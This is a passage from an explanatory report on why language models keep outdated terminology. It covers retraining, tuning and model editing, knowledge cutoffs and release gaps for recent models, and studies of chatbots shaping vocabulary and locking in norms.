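Removing duplicates can make this worse. If a developer deletes new pages that closely resemble old ones, they may discard an article in which editors changed only the name of an illness and keep the version with the old name. Li and colleagues avoided comparing pages across months by default, partly because of this risk.

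Their models were small and untuned, and perplexity measures prediction across all words, so the results are weak evidence about any particular term. No method of continued training beat training from scratch on every test.

### Ratings, edits and classifiers

Another round of preference tuning needs ratings of answers that contain the new term. It costs much less than pretraining, but it can leave old patterns unchanged. For example, preference tuning mostly didn't change which year models' verb tenses implied it was.

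Businesses that rent a model now have fewer ways to fine-tune it. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027. A hospital that wants to teach a model new vocabulary this way will need an open model or another supplier.

Model editing aims to change one association and nothing else. A layer of a language model turns an input, a list of numbers k, into an output by multiplying it by a table of weights W. To make k produce a new output v, an editor can replace W with

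W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new table maps k to exactly v. An input at right angles to k gives the same output as before. If an input partly resembles k, its output changes in proportion to the resemblance. ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, refines this formula to better preserve the outputs for other inputs.

An edit suits an official renaming better than a gradual change because a renaming provides one definite answer to insert. Even then, questions about symptoms, a drug or fertility can all lead a model to write "PCOS", and an edit that fixes its answer to one may leave the others unchanged. The side effects of hundreds of edits would also accumulate.

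Classifiers take less computing to retrain than other complete models. Fine-tuning the one for clinical notes took six hours on eight processors once the data was labeled. Di Bonaventura and colleagues list several earlier attempts to make hate speech classifiers keep learning or adapt to a new period, all with older kinds of models. *HateDebias* (2024) tested methods for making classifiers fairer as new kinds of bias appeared one after another. Methods trained on one kind of bias at a time generally left more bias than methods trained on all the kinds at once.

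That seems to contradict the Italian study of tweets about immigrants, in which adding older tweets made a neural classifier worse. The replay results in *TiC-LM* suggest that old examples help when the task is stable and hurt when it changes quickly, which may explain the difference. A classifier probably needs old examples of long-established slurs but not of arguments about last year's news.

### New releases and old text

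A developer can release a new model without giving it newer text. The table shows the latest cutoffs that developers have stated for some recent models:

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 8, 2026 | 4 months |
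| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 5 months |
| Gemma 4 12B | January 2025 | May 2026 | 16 months |

The dates for Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. For Fable 5.2, the cutoff comes from Anthropic and the release date from endoflife.date, a release tracker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives its launch date on Amazon's cloud. For Gemini, the release column uses the date of the model's description in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. The figures for Gemma, an open model from Google, come from LLM Stats.

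Between September 1 and November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and it lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all of them. A customer who switched to each new Claude model as it came out would have gained abilities but little or no newer vocabulary.

A single cutoff date can also hide differences between domains. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that the model's knowledge extends to March 2026 in some domains but may stop at January 2025 in others, like that of the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Such a model might use the new name for an illness but still write about patients the way people did a year earlier.

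Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for its models, one for training data and one for "reliable" knowledge. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists these as July 2025 and February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A name adopted in spring 2025 would be in the training data, though perhaps too rarely for the model to use it.

Old models also stay in use for a long time. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the dated Claude models retired in 2025 and 2026 lasted 12 to 25 months. Claude Opus 3, whose training data ended in August 2023, was available to developers until January 2026. GPT-4o has a knowledge cutoff of October 1, 2023, and OpenAI plans to shut it down for developers on January 14, 2027, when even its newest training data will be more than three years old.

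Older models sometimes stay in use because users ask for them. OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after some paying users said they needed more time and preferred that model. OpenAI removed it again on February 13, 2026.

Google sometimes moves all of a model's users to a newer one. On October 8, 2026, it began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to that model's successor, eight weeks after the date on the older model's card. This limits drift, but it also means that an app's choice of words can change overnight without any action by its developers. Open models have no shutdown date, because anyone with a copy of the weights can keep running them. A clinic that installed Gemma 4 12B on the day of its release would have started with training text that was already 16 months old, and could still be using the model in 2030.

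### What yearly retraining leaves

How much these ages matter depends on how fast the old term is disappearing:

| Half-life of the old term | Fall in its use one year after the cutoff | Fall after 3.3 years (GPT-4o at its shutdown) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 2% | 6% |
| 8 years | 8% | 24% |
| 2 years | 29% | 68% |

For terms like the addiction terms in the middle row, yearly retraining leaves little drift. A word in 25% of new documents at the cutoff would be in 23% a year later. Lag is the larger problem, because even a newly trained model used such a word 38% more often than current writers did in the earlier calculation, which assumed that the amount of text grows by 30% a year. After a year without an update, the excess grows to 50%. Favoring recent text in training would reduce the excess more than retraining every six months would.

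An official renaming is different, because the model either has the new name or doesn't. Suppose that a developer's cutoffs are p months apart, and that each release follows its cutoff by r months. If a renaming falls on a random date, the wait for a model that could have learned the new name is

average wait = p/2 + r

longest wait = p + r

With yearly cutoffs and a four-month gap, that is 10 months on average and 16 at worst.

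Whether a retrained model learns a new term depends a lot on luck, as the renaming of PCOS to PMOS shows. The change came on May 12, 2026, 12 days after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff. It also came after GPT-5.6's cutoff, so two OpenAI models in a row were released largely without the new name. Claude Fable 5.1, released a week before GPT-6 Astra appeared on Amazon's cloud, could have been trained on about seven weeks of text that used it. Amazon says it will keep GPT-6 Astra available until at least September 8, 2027, almost 16 months after the renaming.

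Developers can bridge such gaps with a notice in the system prompt. Willison (2026) published one in August about the U.S. government's export controls on two Claude models that June. The notice says that Claude can know of these events only from the notice itself, since they happened after its training data ended. A line about PMOS would work the same way and could stay in the prompt until the next training run.

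### How models could hold a norm in place

Two influential papers from 2021 warned that language models could influence norms as well as follow them. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, described a risk of "value-lock", in which a system built on a language model repeats older, less inclusive language after social movements have changed how people talk. "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models", by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, similarly warned that a model trained at one moment could enshrine temporary norms.

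The loop would start when a model learns the old term from its training text and uses it in its answers. People would then paste those answers into reports and web pages, or pick up the term themselves, and the next model would train on their text.

We can estimate the size of the effect with a small model. Let h(t) be the share of people who would choose the old term in year t if they wrote without help, and suppose that it falls at a steady rate λ. Models write a fraction m of all new text, and use the term as often as new text did T years earlier. The term's actual share is then

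x(t) = (1 − m) h(t) + m x(t − T)

If m e^(λT) is less than 1, this settles at

x(t) = h(t) × (1 − m) / (1 − m e^(λT))

So the old term is more common than it would have been, but it declines at the same speed. With λ = 0.083, as for the addiction terms, and models that are five years behind:

| Share of new text that models write | Effect on the old term |
|---|---|
| 13.5% | 9% more common, a delay of 1 year |
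| 50% | twice as common, a delay of almost 9 years |
| 80% | decline slows, half-life rises from 8 years to about 16 |

Above about 66%, the models' habits determine the pace of change. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the models' wording and that people's own preferences don't change. If reading a word in every chatbot answer made people more comfortable with it, h would also fall more slowly, and the norm itself would take longer to change.

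But models could also speed up the old term's decline. If they never used it, its share would drop to (1 − m) h(t). If models wrote half of new text, the term's use would halve at once instead of over eight years. A style guide in the system prompt could have that effect.

### Have people started to talk like chatbots?

Models write a noticeable amount of new text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, cites an analysis of more than 15 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. Some words suddenly became more common than expected, which suggests that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. (The table reuses this figure, but many of those authors may only have asked for help with grammar.) In peer reviews for AI conferences, models may have substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of the text.

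It is harder to establish whether people also change their own vocabulary. Speech is better evidence of this than writing, where a "delve" may have been pasted from a chatbot. The review describes a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which "delve", "meticulous" and other words that ChatGPT overuses rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. The study compared these words with a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, and attributed the rise to the chatbot.

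*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a weaker effect in unscripted spoken English. Many of the words that models overuse had become more common, but the rise was moderate compared with the spikes in writing, and "delve" showed no significant increase. The paper suggests that much of the change in writing comes from people using the tools, not from a change in their own language. It also notes that some of these words were already becoming more common, in which case the models amplified an existing trend. The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish the cause.

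According to the review, the evidence points to learning from human feedback as the source of the overuse, and a follow-up study of a Llama model supports this more directly. In this case, the best-known one of chatbots influencing vocabulary, tuning made certain words more common than they had been in the training text, and some people then apparently picked them up. It is therefore not an example of lock-in, where old text holds back change. Tuning could spread "PMOS" in the same way if the raters liked it.

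The comparison is limited because people have no reason to resist "meticulous", which insults nobody, while a person who objects to "addict" won't start using it just because a chatbot does. Chatbots' influence seems more plausible for people who have no opinion about a term, which for most specialist terms is nearly everyone.

### Testing the lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied the loop for beliefs in general. They start with a mathematical model in which one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes private measurements and also listens to the AI, which in turn learns from everyone's opinions. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence twice when it comes back to them. If the AI gives each person's opinion the weight a, and each person gives the AI's opinion the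 weight b, then the group settles on a wrong answer whenever

(N − 1) × a × b > 1

where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. In simulations with the left side at 0.9, every group approached the truth, and at 1.1 every group became confident of something false. Very large groups don't pass the threshold automatically, because people give less weight to each member of a bigger crowd.

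The unknown number in this model is fixed, and its true value doesn't depend on what people believe. A norm about a term can change, and it depends on what people accept, so if nearly everyone comes to accept a word, they can't all be wrong that it is accepted. The double counting could still matter, because a chatbot that learned "everyone says this" from its users would make each of them surer of it, including those who had begun to have doubts.

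In a second experiment, the small model GPT-4.1 Nano played each of 100 simulated people with opinions on a topic such as population decline. In every round, they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. But the model's own bias may have contributed to this, since it played every part. The simulated people also never met any new evidence, whereas changes in norms usually start with people who introduce something new, such as a campaign against a word.

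The real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned, kept the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. If the loop narrows people's ideas, variety should fall over time, and faster after each model update.

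Over time, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The second prediction had more support, since the trend on the main measure turned downward at all three updates with data. An analysis that followed the most active 1% of users also found a negative effect on all six measures of variety, but the effect was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main one (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. Other changes on the same dates could be responsible.

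Even a solid finding of this kind wouldn't show whether models keep norms from changing or make them change faster, because variety would fall whether chatbots led everyone to keep an old term or to replace it within a year. The studies of vocabulary have a similar gap, since they follow words like "delve" that don't compete with an older, stigmatized term.

The 2024 test of chatbots on addiction hints that chatbots could either slow or speed the adoption of newer terms. A doctor who already followed the official guidance and then copied the chatbots' answers would have helped keep the old terms in use. But most liver transplant centers used those old terms on their websites. If the centers' staff write roughly as their websites do, chatbots may already be leading them to use the newer terms more.
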